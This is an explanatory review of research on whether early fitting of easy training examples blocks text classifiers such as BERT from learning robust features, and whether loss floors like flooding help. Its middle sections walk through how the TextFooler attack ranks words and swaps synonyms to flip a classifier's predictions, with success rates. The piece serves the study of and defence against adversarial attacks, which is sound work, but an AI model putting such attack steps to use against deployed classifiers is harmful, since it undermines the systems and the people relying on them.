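# Early memorisation of easy training examples, the learning of robust features, and loss floors

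## Training loss, adversarial attacks and robust features

A neural network classifier fits some training examples almost at once, others only after many passes over the data, and a few never. A small body of research asks whether fitting an example early limits what the network learns from it. Once the network uses a simple pattern to classify an example correctly with near certainty, further training may do little to teach it the example's more robust features, those that would survive tampering. *Characterizing the Impacts of Instances on Robustness* (Zheng, Xi and colleagues, 2023) makes this claim most directly, for text classifiers, and proposes keeping the training loss on such examples above zero. Any rule that does this is a loss floor. The best known is flooding, which pushes the training loss back up whenever it drops below a chosen level.

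SST-2 is a standard collection of phrases and sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. A classifier learns the label of a training phrase such as "a good time" early, but it is fragile on other inputs. Zheng and colleagues trained a classifier in the ordinary way, and it labelled 92.1% of unaltered test sentences correctly, but only 6.1% when an automatic attack could swap words for synonyms. Could the network have learned something from the many phrases like "a good time" that would have helped against those swaps, and did fitting them so quickly get in the way?

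### What the training loss measures

A classifier gives every class a score and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The training loss here is cross-entropy, minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln p(\text{correct label})$$

An even guess between two classes gives a loss of 0.693. A probability of 0.819 on the correct label gives a loss of 0.2, and 0.999 gives 0.001. A confident mistake, with only 0.01 on the correct label, gives 4.6. To reach a probability of 0.819, the network must score the correct class about 1.5 higher than the other, and to reach 0.999 it needs a gap of about 6.9. The loss never quite reaches zero, so the network can always reduce it slightly by widening the gap.

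Training error is a cruder measure than training loss. It is the share of training examples for which the network gives a wrong class the highest score. An example with 0.51 on the correct label counts as correct, although its loss is still 0.67. A network can therefore reach zero training error while its training loss is well above zero, and ordinary training continues to reduce that loss. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2020) introduced flooding in *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?* They argue that once a network has memorised the data, by which they mean that its training error is zero, reducing the loss further makes it overconfident and worse on test data.

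In each training step, the network processes a small batch of examples, computes their average loss, and adjusts its parameters slightly to lower that loss. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. Most of the experiments on text start from BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of unlabelled text. Its base version has 12 layers and 110 million parameters. Standard fine-tuning briefly trains such a model further on labelled examples of one task. Zheng and colleagues used batches of 32 and five epochs for their final models. With 9,000 film reviews, that batch size gives about 280 updates per epoch, so "early" in this setting can mean the first few hundred updates to a model that has already learned much about English.

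### How an attack on a text classifier works

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly so that the classifier changes its answer but a person would not. The alteration must be limited, or the attacker could simply replace a review with a different one. For images, the attacker may usually add any perturbation δ whose size is at most ε, which can mean that no pixel value changes by more than ε. Words cannot be changed by small numerical amounts, so *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) limits a proxy for the distance between the original sentence and the altered one. Every measurement of robustness depends on a judgement about which changes to permit for the task.

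The 6.1% figure comes from TextFooler, an attack introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019). It is designed for an attacker who can't look inside the model but can submit text and read the predicted probabilities. The attack works in two steps.

TextFooler first ranks the words in a text by importance. It deletes each word in turn and records how far the probability of the correct label drops. For example, if a classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.90 for a hostile review and 0.60 after "contrived" is deleted, the importance of "contrived" is 0.30. If the deletion changes the predicted label, the score also includes the rise in the probability of the new label. TextFooler excludes words such as "the" and "when" from the ranking because replacing them would break the grammar.

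TextFooler then replaces words, starting with the most important. For each one, it gathers up to 50 near-synonyms, keeps those with the same part of speech, and discards any that would change the sentence's meaning too much, according to a separate model that scores sentence similarity. If any of the remaining candidates flip the prediction, the attack picks the one closest in meaning to the original and stops. Otherwise it picks the candidate that most lowers the probability of the correct label and moves to the next word. The attack fails if it runs out of words before the prediction flips. Every choice depends on changes in the attacked model's confidence.

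One of the reviews in the study reads "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality". Changing "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully" reversed the classification given by an LSTM, an older kind of network. Much of the attack's effect comes from the ranking step, which selects the words to change. Against BERT on MR, another set of film reviews, the full attack cut accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. When Jin and colleagues altered the same share of words but picked them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%.

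The altered sentences mostly keep their meaning. Human judges gave the original and altered film reviews the same label 92% of the time. In some of the other cases, the attack arguably changed the right answer. Some altered sentences are just bad English, so a model's mistakes on them don't show much of a weakness. In a test on a different task, for example, the attack changed "shows the ransom money" to "testify the ransom money".

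Accuracy under attack is the share of test examples that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. In the MR experiment, BERT classified about 860 of every 1,000 reviews correctly before the attack and 115 after it. The denominator stays at 1,000, so reviews that BERT misclassified before the attack also count as errors. Some papers also give the attack success rate, which is the share of initially correct answers that the attack overturns. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) reports that BERT's accuracy on SST-2 was 93.2% on clean text and 25.3% under TextFooler, with an attack success rate of 72.7%.

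That 25.3% is well above the 6.1% that Zheng and colleagues reported, although the model, dataset and attack have the same names in both studies. Zhang and colleagues allowed TextFooler to change at most 15% of the words, while Zheng and colleagues ran it with a software library's default settings, which probably explains a good part of the gap. Jin and colleagues also found that settings matter. When they removed the check on sentence similarity, BERT's accuracy under attack on MR fell from 11.5% to 6.2%. Accuracy under attack means little without the attack settings, and comparisons are safest between models that the same team attacked in the same way.

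The usual defence is adversarial training, which puts the attack inside the training loop. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) gave it its standard form as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, x and y for an example and its label, L for the loss, and Δ for the set of permitted perturbations. The inner step searches for the perturbation that raises the loss the most, the outer step adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on that perturbed example, and the two alternate. For text, the inner search is very slow because it tries out word swaps at every update. Many methods instead perturb the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the network, which can be changed by small amounts. Others run an attack once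 against an ordinary model and add the resulting sentences to the training set. Jin and colleagues did this with BERT on MR and raised accuracy under attack from 11.5% to 18.7%, a modest gain. A loss floor is appealing because it needs no attack during the updates.

### Robust and non-robust features

A network that classifies 92% of reviews correctly can still fail badly when a few words are replaced with synonyms. One influential explanation is that it has learned patterns that do predict the label but that small changes to the input can disrupt. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar et al., 2018) shows how this can happen in an artificial task simple enough to work out by hand. The label is +1 or −1. One feature equals the label 95% of the time, and many weaker features are each mostly noise but slightly correlated with the label.

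Suppose there are 1,600 weak features, each shifted by 0.1 towards the label, with noise of standard deviation 1. Any one of them predicts the label barely better than chance, but their average is right more than 99.9% of the time because the noise cancels. A classifier trained for accuracy will therefore rely on the average. An attacker who can move every feature by up to 0.2 can shift the weak features 0.1 away from the label instead, which makes the classifier wrong more than 99.9% of the time. The same attack is too small to turn a +1 into a −1, so a classifier that used only the strong feature would score 95% with or without the attacker. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a trade-off between accuracy on clean data and accuracy under attack is unavoidable in this task. A classifier with 99% accuracy on clean data can have at most 19% accuracy under attack. They also showed that a linear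 classifier learns to rely on the weak features under ordinary training and on the strong feature under adversarial training.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, turned the idea into general definitions. A feature f is any function that assigns a number to an input, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With labels of +1 and −1, the feature is useful if it correlates with the label on average, that is, if for some positive ρ

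$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho.$$

It is a robust feature if the correlation survives the worst that the attacker can do to each input, so that for some positive γ

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma.$$

A useful non-robust feature passes the test on clean data, but the attacker can turn its correlation with the label negative.

In a film review, a non-robust feature might be a score that counts each word for or against the film, depending on whether the word appears more often in positive or negative training reviews. "Contrived" appears mostly in negative reviews, so it counts against the film. If "engineered" happens to appear more often in positive ones, replacing "contrived" with "engineered" moves the score the wrong way, though the complaint is unchanged. A feature that treated "good", "nice", "fine" and "great" alike, as signs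 of approval, would stay the same if one were swapped for another, so it would be robust to synonyms. A misspelling might still defeat it, since a feature is robust only relative to the changes the attacker is allowed to make.

Ordinary training does not distinguish robust features from non-robust ones, since using any predictive feature lowers the loss. To show that both kinds exist in real data, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. For each training image, they started from an unrelated picture and altered it until it produced nearly the same internal activations in an adversarially trained network. The new images kept mainly the features that a robust network uses. A new network trained on them without adversarial attacks was fairly robust on the original test set. When they repeated the procedure using a non-robust network to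 make the images, the newly trained network had good accuracy but almost no robustness.

In another experiment, they perturbed each image until a standard network assigned it to a different class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the whole training set now looked mislabelled. A network trained on it still did well on normal test images, so the perturbations must have contained features that generalise.

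The rebuilt images matter more for the question of early fitting because they show that ordinary training can produce a robust model if, in the training data, robust features are the most useful for predicting the labels. Zheng and colleagues hope to get roughly this result from a well-chosen subset of an existing dataset.

The feature account doesn't cover every adversarial example, as Ilyas and colleagues noted. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes inputs it calls adversarial bugs, which exploit a blind spot in one particular set of weights and involve no feature of the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) gives reasons to doubt that noise-like patterns should count as useful features. If bugs are common, a rise in accuracy under attack could come from fewer blind spots, and then it would not be evidence about robust features. The link between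 accuracy under attack and robust features is even weaker for text. Zhang and colleagues inserted a layer between BERT and its classifier to remove information the task did not need, and accuracy under TextFooler on SST-2 rose from 25.3% to 37.6% with clean accuracy about the same. This fits the idea that the layer removes non-robust features, but the gain alone can't show which features it removed.

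### The account in four premises

With these terms the argument for loss floors comes apart into four claims:

1. In ordinary training the network fits easy examples first. Their loss falls quickly and stays low, while the loss on hard examples lags behind.
2. The easy examples carry robust features, so that a network which learned them properly would resist attacks better.
3. The loss on these examples gets close to zero before the network has learned their robust features, because a simpler pattern is enough to get the label right.
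4. A loss floor lets the learning go on, and what the network goes on to learn includes the robust features.

Zheng and colleagues' argument is about robust instances, their term for training examples on which the model's loss stays low during training even under perturbation. They report that these examples are also easy to learn, but the robust examples and the easy ones are not necessarily the same.

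The claim about loss floors requires the most assumptions. Even if near-zero loss stops learning too soon, further learning would not necessarily produce robust features, since ordinary training does not favour them. In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, the fragile features are the better predictors, and keeping the training loss at 0.2 would not change that. For a loss floor to help, something about the easy examples, or about how training proceeds once it can no longer settle, has to favour robust features.

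## Which training examples are easy and which are robust

A training example can be easy without being robust, but the argument for loss floors treats the easy examples as the ones that carry robust features. Easiness depends on how a network learns the example in ordinary training, while robustness depends on whether the network's answer changes when somebody alters the example. A classifier could learn "a contrived plot" within a few hundred updates, never get it wrong again, and still change its answer when "contrived" becomes "engineered".

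### Measures of easiness

By the simplest measure, an example is easy if its training loss is small at some chosen point in training. A cruder measure is whether the network classifies the example correctly after one epoch. Both rely on a single point in training, but a network that classifies an example correctly after the first epoch may misclassify it after the third. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) therefore tracked every example throughout training.

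They counted two kinds of event. A learning event happens when the network classifies an example correctly after getting it wrong at the previous check, and a forgetting event is the reverse. Checking the whole training set after every update would take too much computation, so they checked an example only when it came up in a batch, which is about once per epoch. If the network's answers for one picture over six epochs are wrong, right, right, wrong, right, right, that makes two learning events and one forgetting event. An example is unforgettable if the network learns it at some point and never gets it wrong afterwards.

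In all five of Toneva and colleagues' runs, 91.7% of the training examples in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, were unforgettable, compared with 31.3% in CIFAR-10. The unforgettable CIFAR-10 pictures tend to show their subject plainly, such as a plane against a clear sky. When the researchers gave a random 20% of the pictures new labels, none of the mislabelled ones was unforgettable. The number of times each example was forgotten was similar across training runs with different random starts, with an average correlation of 0.89 between runs.

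Networks mostly learn the unforgettable examples early, and the loss on them may well be low for most of training. But Toneva and colleagues found only a moderate rank correlation, 0.56, between when a network first got an example right and how many times it later forgot it (1 would mean identical orderings and 0 no relation). Networks later forget some of the examples they learn quickly. An easy example here therefore means one whose loss falls quickly and then stays low.

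For text, the usual tool is the data map, which Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Dataset Cartography*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a bigger relative of BERT, and at the end of each epoch *e* they noted the probability $p_e$ that the model gave to an example's correct label. Over *E* epochs this yields two numbers per example:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e, \qquad \text{variability} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\left(p_e - \text{confidence}\right)^2}$$

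Plotting confidence against variability gives the map. Easy-to-learn examples have high confidence and low variability, and they make up most of each dataset. Hard-to-learn examples have low confidence and low variability, because the model gets them wrong throughout training. Ambiguous examples have high variability, because the model's predictions for them keep changing.

Swayamdipta and colleagues then trained new models on a third of the data at a time. One of their datasets was WinoGrande, where the model has to decide which of two nouns fills a gap in a sentence. A model trained on all the data scored 79.7% on WinoGrande's own validation set and 86.0% on a similar test from another source. Training on the third with the highest confidence gave 69.4% and 83.9%, worse than training on a third picked at random. Training on the most ambiguous third gave 78.7% and 87.6%. Easy examples were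 still necessary to get training started. Models trained on only the most ambiguous 17% performed at chance, and replacing a tenth of that subset with easy examples was enough to fix this.

Toneva and colleagues found something similar with images. They removed the 30% of CIFAR-10 training images that the network forgot least often, and a network trained on the rest reached about the same test accuracy.

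These results are some evidence against the idea that easy examples contain something valuable that the network has failed to learn. They don't refute it, since neither team ran a word-swapping attack or anything like it. The closest test used a question-answering set built to mislead models, on which Swayamdipta and colleagues again got their best result by training on ambiguous examples (83.9%, compared with 81.7% for the full training set).

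Examples can be hard for different reasons. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple detector to flag WinoGrande examples as mislabelled on the basis of low confidence, then relabelled a sample by hand. Of the flagged examples, 67% were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the others. But a high difficulty score can also mark a rare example that the network has to memorise to do well, as *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026) notes in reviewing earlier work.

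### The robustness of a single example

None of these measures involves an attacker. Raina and Gales (2023), in *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*, define the robustness of an individual text by the smallest change that alters the model's answer:

$$\hat{\delta}(x) = \min\left\{\, G(x,\tilde{x}) \;:\; \tilde{x} \in A(x),\; F(\tilde{x}) \neq F(x) \,\right\}$$

Here F is the trained classifier, A(x) is the set of altered texts the attack may produce from x, and G measures how far an altered text is from the original, for instance with a model of sentence similarity. A text is attackable if this smallest change is below a low threshold and robust if it is above a higher one. Many texts fall between the two thresholds and are neither.

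Researchers sometimes treat easiness and robustness as the same property. *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias* (2024) lists adversarial robustness as one way to score an example's difficulty. This is partly reasonable, because an example that the model classifies with confidence should be far from the boundary between classes and so harder to push across it. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that, in adversarially trained image models, attacks increase the difficulty of hard examples more than that of easy ones.

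A model's confidence is still a poor guide to which examples are attackable or robust. Raina and Gales tried to identify the attackable film reviews in SST-2 from the target model's confidence, and compared this with a small network trained to detect them. They scored both methods with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a method finds most of the right examples and flags few wrong ones. Confidence scored 0.24 and the trained detector 0.46. The scores were much closer for robust reviews, at 0.45 and 0.48, but for robust examples in a set of tweets they were 0.10 and 0.22. Raina and Gales (2023) had already concluded from experiments on images, in *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, that a model's uncertainty is an inadequate stand-in for distance to the decision boundary.

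Different attacks on images give nearly the same ranking of examples, but attacks on text don't. Raina and Gales ranked SST-2 reviews by how large a change TextFooler needed, then ranked them again using BAE, an attack that gets its replacement words from a language model. The rank correlation was 0.06 for BERT and stayed below 0.2 for the other models and the tweets. TextFooler changed BERT's answer on 80.7% of the reviews that BERT had classified correctly, while at least one of four attacks succeeded on 96.1% of them. Each attack has its own rules about which substitutions it may try, so a review that withstands one attack may be easy to attack with another.

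### Sensitivity, variability and flip rate

Zheng and colleagues adapted the data map by replacing the probability on the unaltered example with the loss under attack. They perturbed the word embeddings instead of swapping words so that they could score every training example in every epoch.

In each epoch the method adds a small perturbation to an example's embeddings and then adjusts it in eight steps, each in the direction that raises the loss. The loss at the end of these steps is the adversarial loss for that epoch. The method also registers whether the perturbation has flipped the model's prediction. After ten epochs each example has ten adversarial losses, which the method boils down to three statistics. Sensitivity is their mean and variability their standard deviation:

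$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} \ell_e^{\,\text{adv}}, \qquad \text{variability} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\left(\ell_e^{\,\text{adv}} - \text{sensitivity}\right)^2}$$

Flip rate is the share of epochs in which the perturbation flips the prediction.

In an invented example, a model trains for three epochs on two phrases, "a lovely film" (positive) and "a contrived plot" (negative). Without any perturbation, the model gives the correct labels of both phrases the same probabilities over the three epochs.

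| Epoch | Both phrases, unperturbed: probability of correct label | "a lovely film", perturbed: probability / loss | "a contrived plot", perturbed: probability / loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.80 / 0.22 | 0.30 / 1.20 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.85 / 0.16 | 0.20 / 1.61 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.90 / 0.11 | 0.25 / 1.39 |

"A lovely film" and "a contrived plot" occupy the same spot on Swayamdipta and colleagues' map, with a confidence of 0.97 and almost no variability, so both are very easy. Under perturbation, "a lovely film" has a sensitivity of 0.16, a variability of 0.05 and a flip rate of 0. "A contrived plot" has a sensitivity of 1.40, a variability of 0.17 and a flip rate of 1, which means the perturbation overturned the correct answer every time.

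Zheng and colleagues' map plots sensitivity against variability. Robust instances, like "a lovely film", have low values of both. Non-robust instances, like "a contrived plot", have high sensitivity and low variability, so the perturbation reliably worsens the model's predictions on them. Swing instances have high variability. For example, a phrase with adversarial losses of 0.1, 1.6 and 0.2 would have a variability of about 0.7. The types have no natural boundaries, so for their experiments Zheng and colleagues took the top 10%, 30% or 50% of the training set for each type. At 50%, the three subsets have to overlap, and the swing subset shares examples with at least one of the others.

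### Training on half the data

If robust instances carry robust features, a model trained only on them should resist attacks better. Zheng and colleagues tested this with ordinary fine-tuning on each half of the data, without a loss floor or adversarial training. They used SST-2 and QQP, a dataset for detecting whether two questions mean the same thing. The table gives percentage accuracy on unaltered test examples and under TextFooler. The last row shows results for a half they chose by ordinary training loss.

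| Training data | SST-2, clean | SST-2, under attack | QQP, clean | QQP, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 92.1 | 6.1 | 90.1 | 20.8 |
| Robust half | 91.1 | 23.9 | 75.5 | 28.7 |
| Swing half | 91.6 | 17.2 | 88.9 | 20.6 |
| Non-robust half | 93.1 | 4.7 | 86.2 | 18.3 |
| Half with low, stable training loss | 90.7 | 12.7 | 76.7 | 14.5 |

On SST-2, training on the robust half nearly quadrupled accuracy under attack and lowered clean accuracy by one point. Training on the non-robust half gave the best clean accuracy in the table and the worst accuracy under attack. This is what we would expect if models learn fragile but predictive features from the non-robust phrases. The smaller amount of data cannot explain the difference, because both halves are the same size.

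The result on QQP is much less attractive. Accuracy under attack rose by 7.9 points, but clean accuracy fell by 14.6. The model trained on the robust half gets about a quarter of ordinary question pairs wrong, where the model trained on everything gets a tenth wrong. Hardly anyone would make that trade. Whatever the discarded half of QQP contains, the model needs it for the task. (The clean figure for QQP's non-robust half is also a little uncertain, because another of Zheng and colleagues' tables gives 87.0.)

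Zheng and colleagues ran the attacks on 1,000 test examples, so each figure for accuracy under attack has a margin of error of roughly three percentage points either way. The gains from the robust half exceed that margin on both datasets. The tables don't show how much the results would vary if the models were retrained from a different random start.

Sensitivity seems to account for most of the benefit. When Zheng and colleagues chose the half with the lowest sensitivity and ignored the other statistics, accuracy under attack was 21.0% on SST-2 and 24.7% on QQP, not far below the robust half. The half with the lowest variability gave 5.8% and 10.3%, which is worse than using all the data. Low variability evidently doesn't help when the adversarial loss is consistently high. Choosing the half with the lowest flip rate gave 12.8% and 21.4%.

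The results for smaller subsets are harder to reconcile with the account. The most robust 10% of SST-2 should be the purest source of robust features, but training on it gave only 9.9% accuracy under attack. The top 30% gave 11.5%, and accuracy rose sharply with the top 50%. Perhaps a model needs a certain amount of data before robust features become useful, or perhaps moderately robust phrases contribute something that the most robust ones lack. Phrases such as "a good time" may be too simple to teach a model much about synonyms.

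### Easy examples that are not robust

The last row of the table bears directly on whether easy examples are robust. Zheng and colleagues made the same kind of map from the ordinary training loss and took the half of the examples for which that loss was low and stable. These examples roughly fit any of the definitions of easy given above. Training on them gave 12.7% accuracy under attack on SST-2 and 14.5% on QQP, in each case about half the accuracy from training on the robust half. The QQP figure was also lower than the 20.8% for a model trained on the full set.

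On both datasets, models trained on the easy half and models trained on the robust half scored within about a point of each other on unaltered text, so clean accuracy can't account for their difference in robustness.

On SST-2, however, the advantage appears only at this size. With 30% of the data, the robust and easy examples were about level, at 11.5% and 11.2%. With 10%, the easy examples did better, at 13.8% against 9.9%. On QQP the robust examples were well ahead at every size. QQP therefore gives clearer evidence that easiness and robustness are different properties, but it is also the dataset on which choosing robust examples has such a large downside.

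This is consistent with Zheng and colleagues' report that robust instances are easy to learn, which their measure almost guarantees. The perturbation is a search for a higher loss, so an example's adversarial loss will normally be at least as high as its ordinary loss. If the adversarial loss stays low throughout training, the ordinary loss must be low as well. But the ordinary loss can be low when the adversarial loss is high, as "a contrived plot" shows. Robust instances are therefore nearly all easy, but many easy examples may be fragile, and easy examples are the majority in the datasets that Swayamdipta and colleagues mapped.

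This evidence suggests that only some easy examples carry robust features, and an ordinary loss curve won't show which ones. A loss floor on every easy example would also keep the fragile ones influencing training. Zheng and colleagues apply theirs only to the robust ones.

Hard examples on the training-loss map behave as the work on mislabelled data would suggest. A model trained on the hardest 10% of QQP, where the loss was high and stable, got only 20.5% of unaltered test pairs right. That is far worse than guessing between the two possible answers, so many of those examples must push the model towards the wrong one. Training on the 10% of SST-2 with the most variable loss also failed, giving 34.1% accuracy on unaltered test examples, much as RoBERTa had failed when trained on small ambiguous subsets of WinoGrande.

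### What the most robust phrases look like

Zheng and colleagues list ten SST-2 examples of each type. They describe the robust ones as having straightforward patterns that people find easy to understand, and most of the others as ambiguous and hard even for humans. The robust list fits this description, with examples such as "have a great time", "bright shining star" and "a lovely and beautifully photographed romance".

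The non-robust list fits it less well. A few entries are puzzling, such as "hard-driving narcissism is a given", but no reader would hesitate over "cloying messages and irksome characters" or "painful, horrifying and oppressively tragic". These phrases are as plain as the robust ones, though they differ in other ways.

The robust and non-robust phrases differ most obviously in their labels. Nine of the ten robust phrases are positive, and all ten of the non-robust ones are negative. The swing list is mixed, with seven negative phrases and three positive. The robust phrases praise films in very common words, such as "good", "great" and "lovely", while the non-robust ones use rarer words like "mawkish" and "irksome". The robust list also contains near-duplicates, including "a good time" and "have a good time", and two versions of a phrase about a "beautifully crafted import".

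This observation comes from twenty examples that Zheng and colleagues chose as illustrations, so it can't establish what the other tens of thousands look like. But it raises the possibility that sensitivity partly measures something other than robust features. If the model tends to predict "positive" whenever its input is perturbed, positive phrases would keep a low loss under perturbation and negative phrases would not, whatever features they contained. Near-duplicates could also keep a phrase's loss low under perturbation, because several versions of the phrase with the same label train the model on inputs close to it.

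The model trained on the robust half of SST-2 reached 91.1% clean accuracy. It would probably have done badly on negative test sentences if it had seen hardly any negative phrases, so the robust half as a whole is probably much less lopsided than its top ten phrases. A serious label imbalance is more plausible on QQP, where clean accuracy dropped to 75.5%. Training on the most robust half of each class, chosen separately, would show how much of the gain remains when the labels are balanced.

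## Whether easy examples are memorised before their robust features are learned

Training on the robust half of SST-2 gave a much more robust classifier than training on all of it, so Zheng and colleagues asked why the robust examples help so little when mixed with the others. They answer that the network fits these examples through simple patterns, bringing the loss on them close to zero before it has learned their robust features. They call this overfitting and connect it with the finding that networks "memorise" easy patterns before hard and noisy ones. But researchers use "memorising" in at least three senses, and fitting the phrase "a good time" doesn't clearly count as any of them.

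### What it means to memorise an example

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) showed that a network can memorise an entire training set. It replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one, so the labels had no relationship to the pictures and the network could fit them only by memorising. With unchanged training settings, the network still fitted the training set perfectly. It was wrong on 90% of new pictures, the same as guessing among ten classes.

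"A good time" differs from a randomly labelled example because its label follows from its words and many other training phrases resemble it. But the random-label result shows that a network can fit an example without learning anything that helps with other examples, so a near-zero loss on "a good time" isn't enough to tell whether the network memorised the phrase or learned robust features.

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) defined memorising as whatever a network does when it trains on noise, and tested whether networks treat real data the same way. They trained a network on MNIST digits for one epoch, 100 times from different random starts, and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. The network classified many real digits correctly nearly every time and misclassified others nearly every time. When noise replaced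 the images, the examples' error rates differed about as much as chance would produce. Arpit and colleagues conjecture that simple patterns explain the easy digits and that the network reliably learns those patterns within the first epoch.

They also trained networks with between 20% and 80% of the labels randomised. Accuracy on validation images peaked while the network was still getting many training examples wrong, then fell as the network fitted the random labels. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) gives the usual explanation, that examples sharing a pattern push the parameters in the same direction, whereas noisy examples push in inconsistent directions that largely cancel out in the early updates.

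In this second sense, memorising happens late in training, and "a good time" falls in the early phase. Zheng and colleagues nearly reverse this wording when they write that networks first memorise easy patterns. They draw on the earlier work for the order of learning, easy before hard, which is well supported.

The same is roughly true of BERT. *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) fine-tuned BERT to pick out names in text and found that it first learns simple patterns that explain as much of the data as possible, then enters a settling phase in which further training does not cause overfitting. A pretrained image network fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 had no settling phase and began memorising noisy examples immediately. So results from image networks, especially those about late training, may not transfer to fine-tuned language models.

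Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, offers a definition that applies to a single example. Train many models with the example and many without it, and compare how often they classify it correctly:

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[\text{correct on } x_i \mid \text{trained with } x_i] - \Pr[\text{correct on } x_i \mid \text{trained without } x_i]$$

The model has memorised the label if the difference exceeds a threshold such as 0.5. *SoK* (2023), a review of work on memorisation, describes this difference as an example's influence on its own correct prediction.

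Suppose all 100 models trained with "a good time" classify it correctly, as do 99 of 100 models trained without it. Its score is the difference, 0.01. SST-2 also contains "two towers outdoes its spectacle", labelled positive. If 95 of 100 models classify that phrase correctly when trained with it, but only 30 of 100 do when trained without it, its score is 0.65. These numbers are invented, but a phrase of plain praise should score very low, because models can learn its label from the many similar phrases in the training set.

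Feldman also argued that memorising is often useful. If a training set contains only one example of a rare kind, the model may be unable to predict its label from the rest of the data or to tell the example from a useless outlier. It then has to fit both to do well on the rare kind. In one illustrative distribution, where about 17% of the examples appear only once, a learner that didn't fit the data well would have an error rate about seven percentage points above the best possible. Memorising "A good time" has no such benefit, because the model would get it right anyway.

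The definition counts only right and wrong answers, so it doesn't measure changes in confidence. A model that never saw "a good time" might give it a 0.95 probability of being positive, while one that trained on it for several epochs might give it 0.999. Both are right, but the loss is 0.051 for the first model and 0.001 for the second. The argument for loss floors is about this further drop in loss. *On the Over-Memorization During Natural, Robust and Catastrophic Overfitting* (2023) uses "over-memorization" in a similar way, for networks that suddenly become highly confident about certain training examples and stay that way while their generalisation gets worse.

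The claim is therefore easier to assess without the word "memorise". Put another way, the network fits the easy example early and overconfidently by using a simple pattern, perhaps just the word "good", before it has learned the features that would keep its answer from changing when a word is swapped for a synonym.

### Which features come first

Arpit and colleagues found that networks learn patterns before they memorise noise, but this order does not show whether the early patterns are robust. The word "good", for example, could be part of a fragile word count or of a robust feature that treats "good" and "great" alike.

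Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, addressed this directly for images, and they found that robust features tend to come first. They worked with a theory of extremely wide networks trained in very small steps. In that limit, and with squared error as the loss, the network's prediction is a sum of fixed features, and training fits each one at its own speed:

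$$\text{share of feature } i \text{ fitted by time } t = 1 - e^{-\eta \lambda_i t}$$

Here η is the learning rate, and the eigenvalue λᵢ, which can be computed from the training data and the architecture, sets how fast the network fits feature i. If one feature has λ = 1 and another has λ = 0.1, the network has fitted 95% of the first and 26% of the second when ηt reaches 3.

Tsilivis and Kempe computed these features for MNIST and for the cars and planes in CIFAR-10. They scored each feature by how accurately it classified new images, before and after an attack on that feature. The features with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust, while many of the useful but fragile ones had smaller eigenvalues. Ordinary training would therefore learn robust features first and fragile ones later, making the network less robust over time. When they trained wide networks on the cars and planes, the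 networks eventually had 0% accuracy under attack.

If text classifiers behaved like this, the account would have the order backwards. A loss floor might still help, but for the opposite reason, by stopping training before the network learned too many fragile features. But there are good reasons to doubt that the result carries over. Fine-tuned BERT has already learned most of its features from unlabelled text, and it isn't close to the idealised limit. The standard for robustness was also lenient, since a feature counted as robust if its accuracy under attack was clearly above zero. Tsilivis and Kempe could not obtain a classifier that was both useful and robust by keeping only the robust features.

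Theory about fine-tuning is less specific. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) analyses a task like that of Tsipras and colleagues, with one strong feature and many weak ones, and concludes that updating all of a pretrained model's parameters lets it combine more of the non-robust features. This is a reason to expect a fine-tuned model to use non-robust features, but it doesn't settle when the model learns them. For text, the most direct evidence about timing comes from Zheng and colleagues.

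### Loss and robustness on the robust half

When BERT was fine-tuned on the robust half of SST-2 for five epochs, the training loss fell faster than it did on the non-robust half and came close to zero. The test loss rose, but so did accuracy under attack, which was still improving when the training loss was almost zero.

Zheng and colleagues interpret the rising test loss as overfitting. This is fair if overfitting means overconfidence, but a rising loss doesn't imply that the model makes more mistakes. Suppose a model gets 91 of 100 test sentences right throughout training. Early on, it gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on those 91 and 0.2 on the other nine, and the average loss is 0.24. Later the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, and the average loss is 0.42. The loss rises because the model has become more confident in its nine wrong answers.

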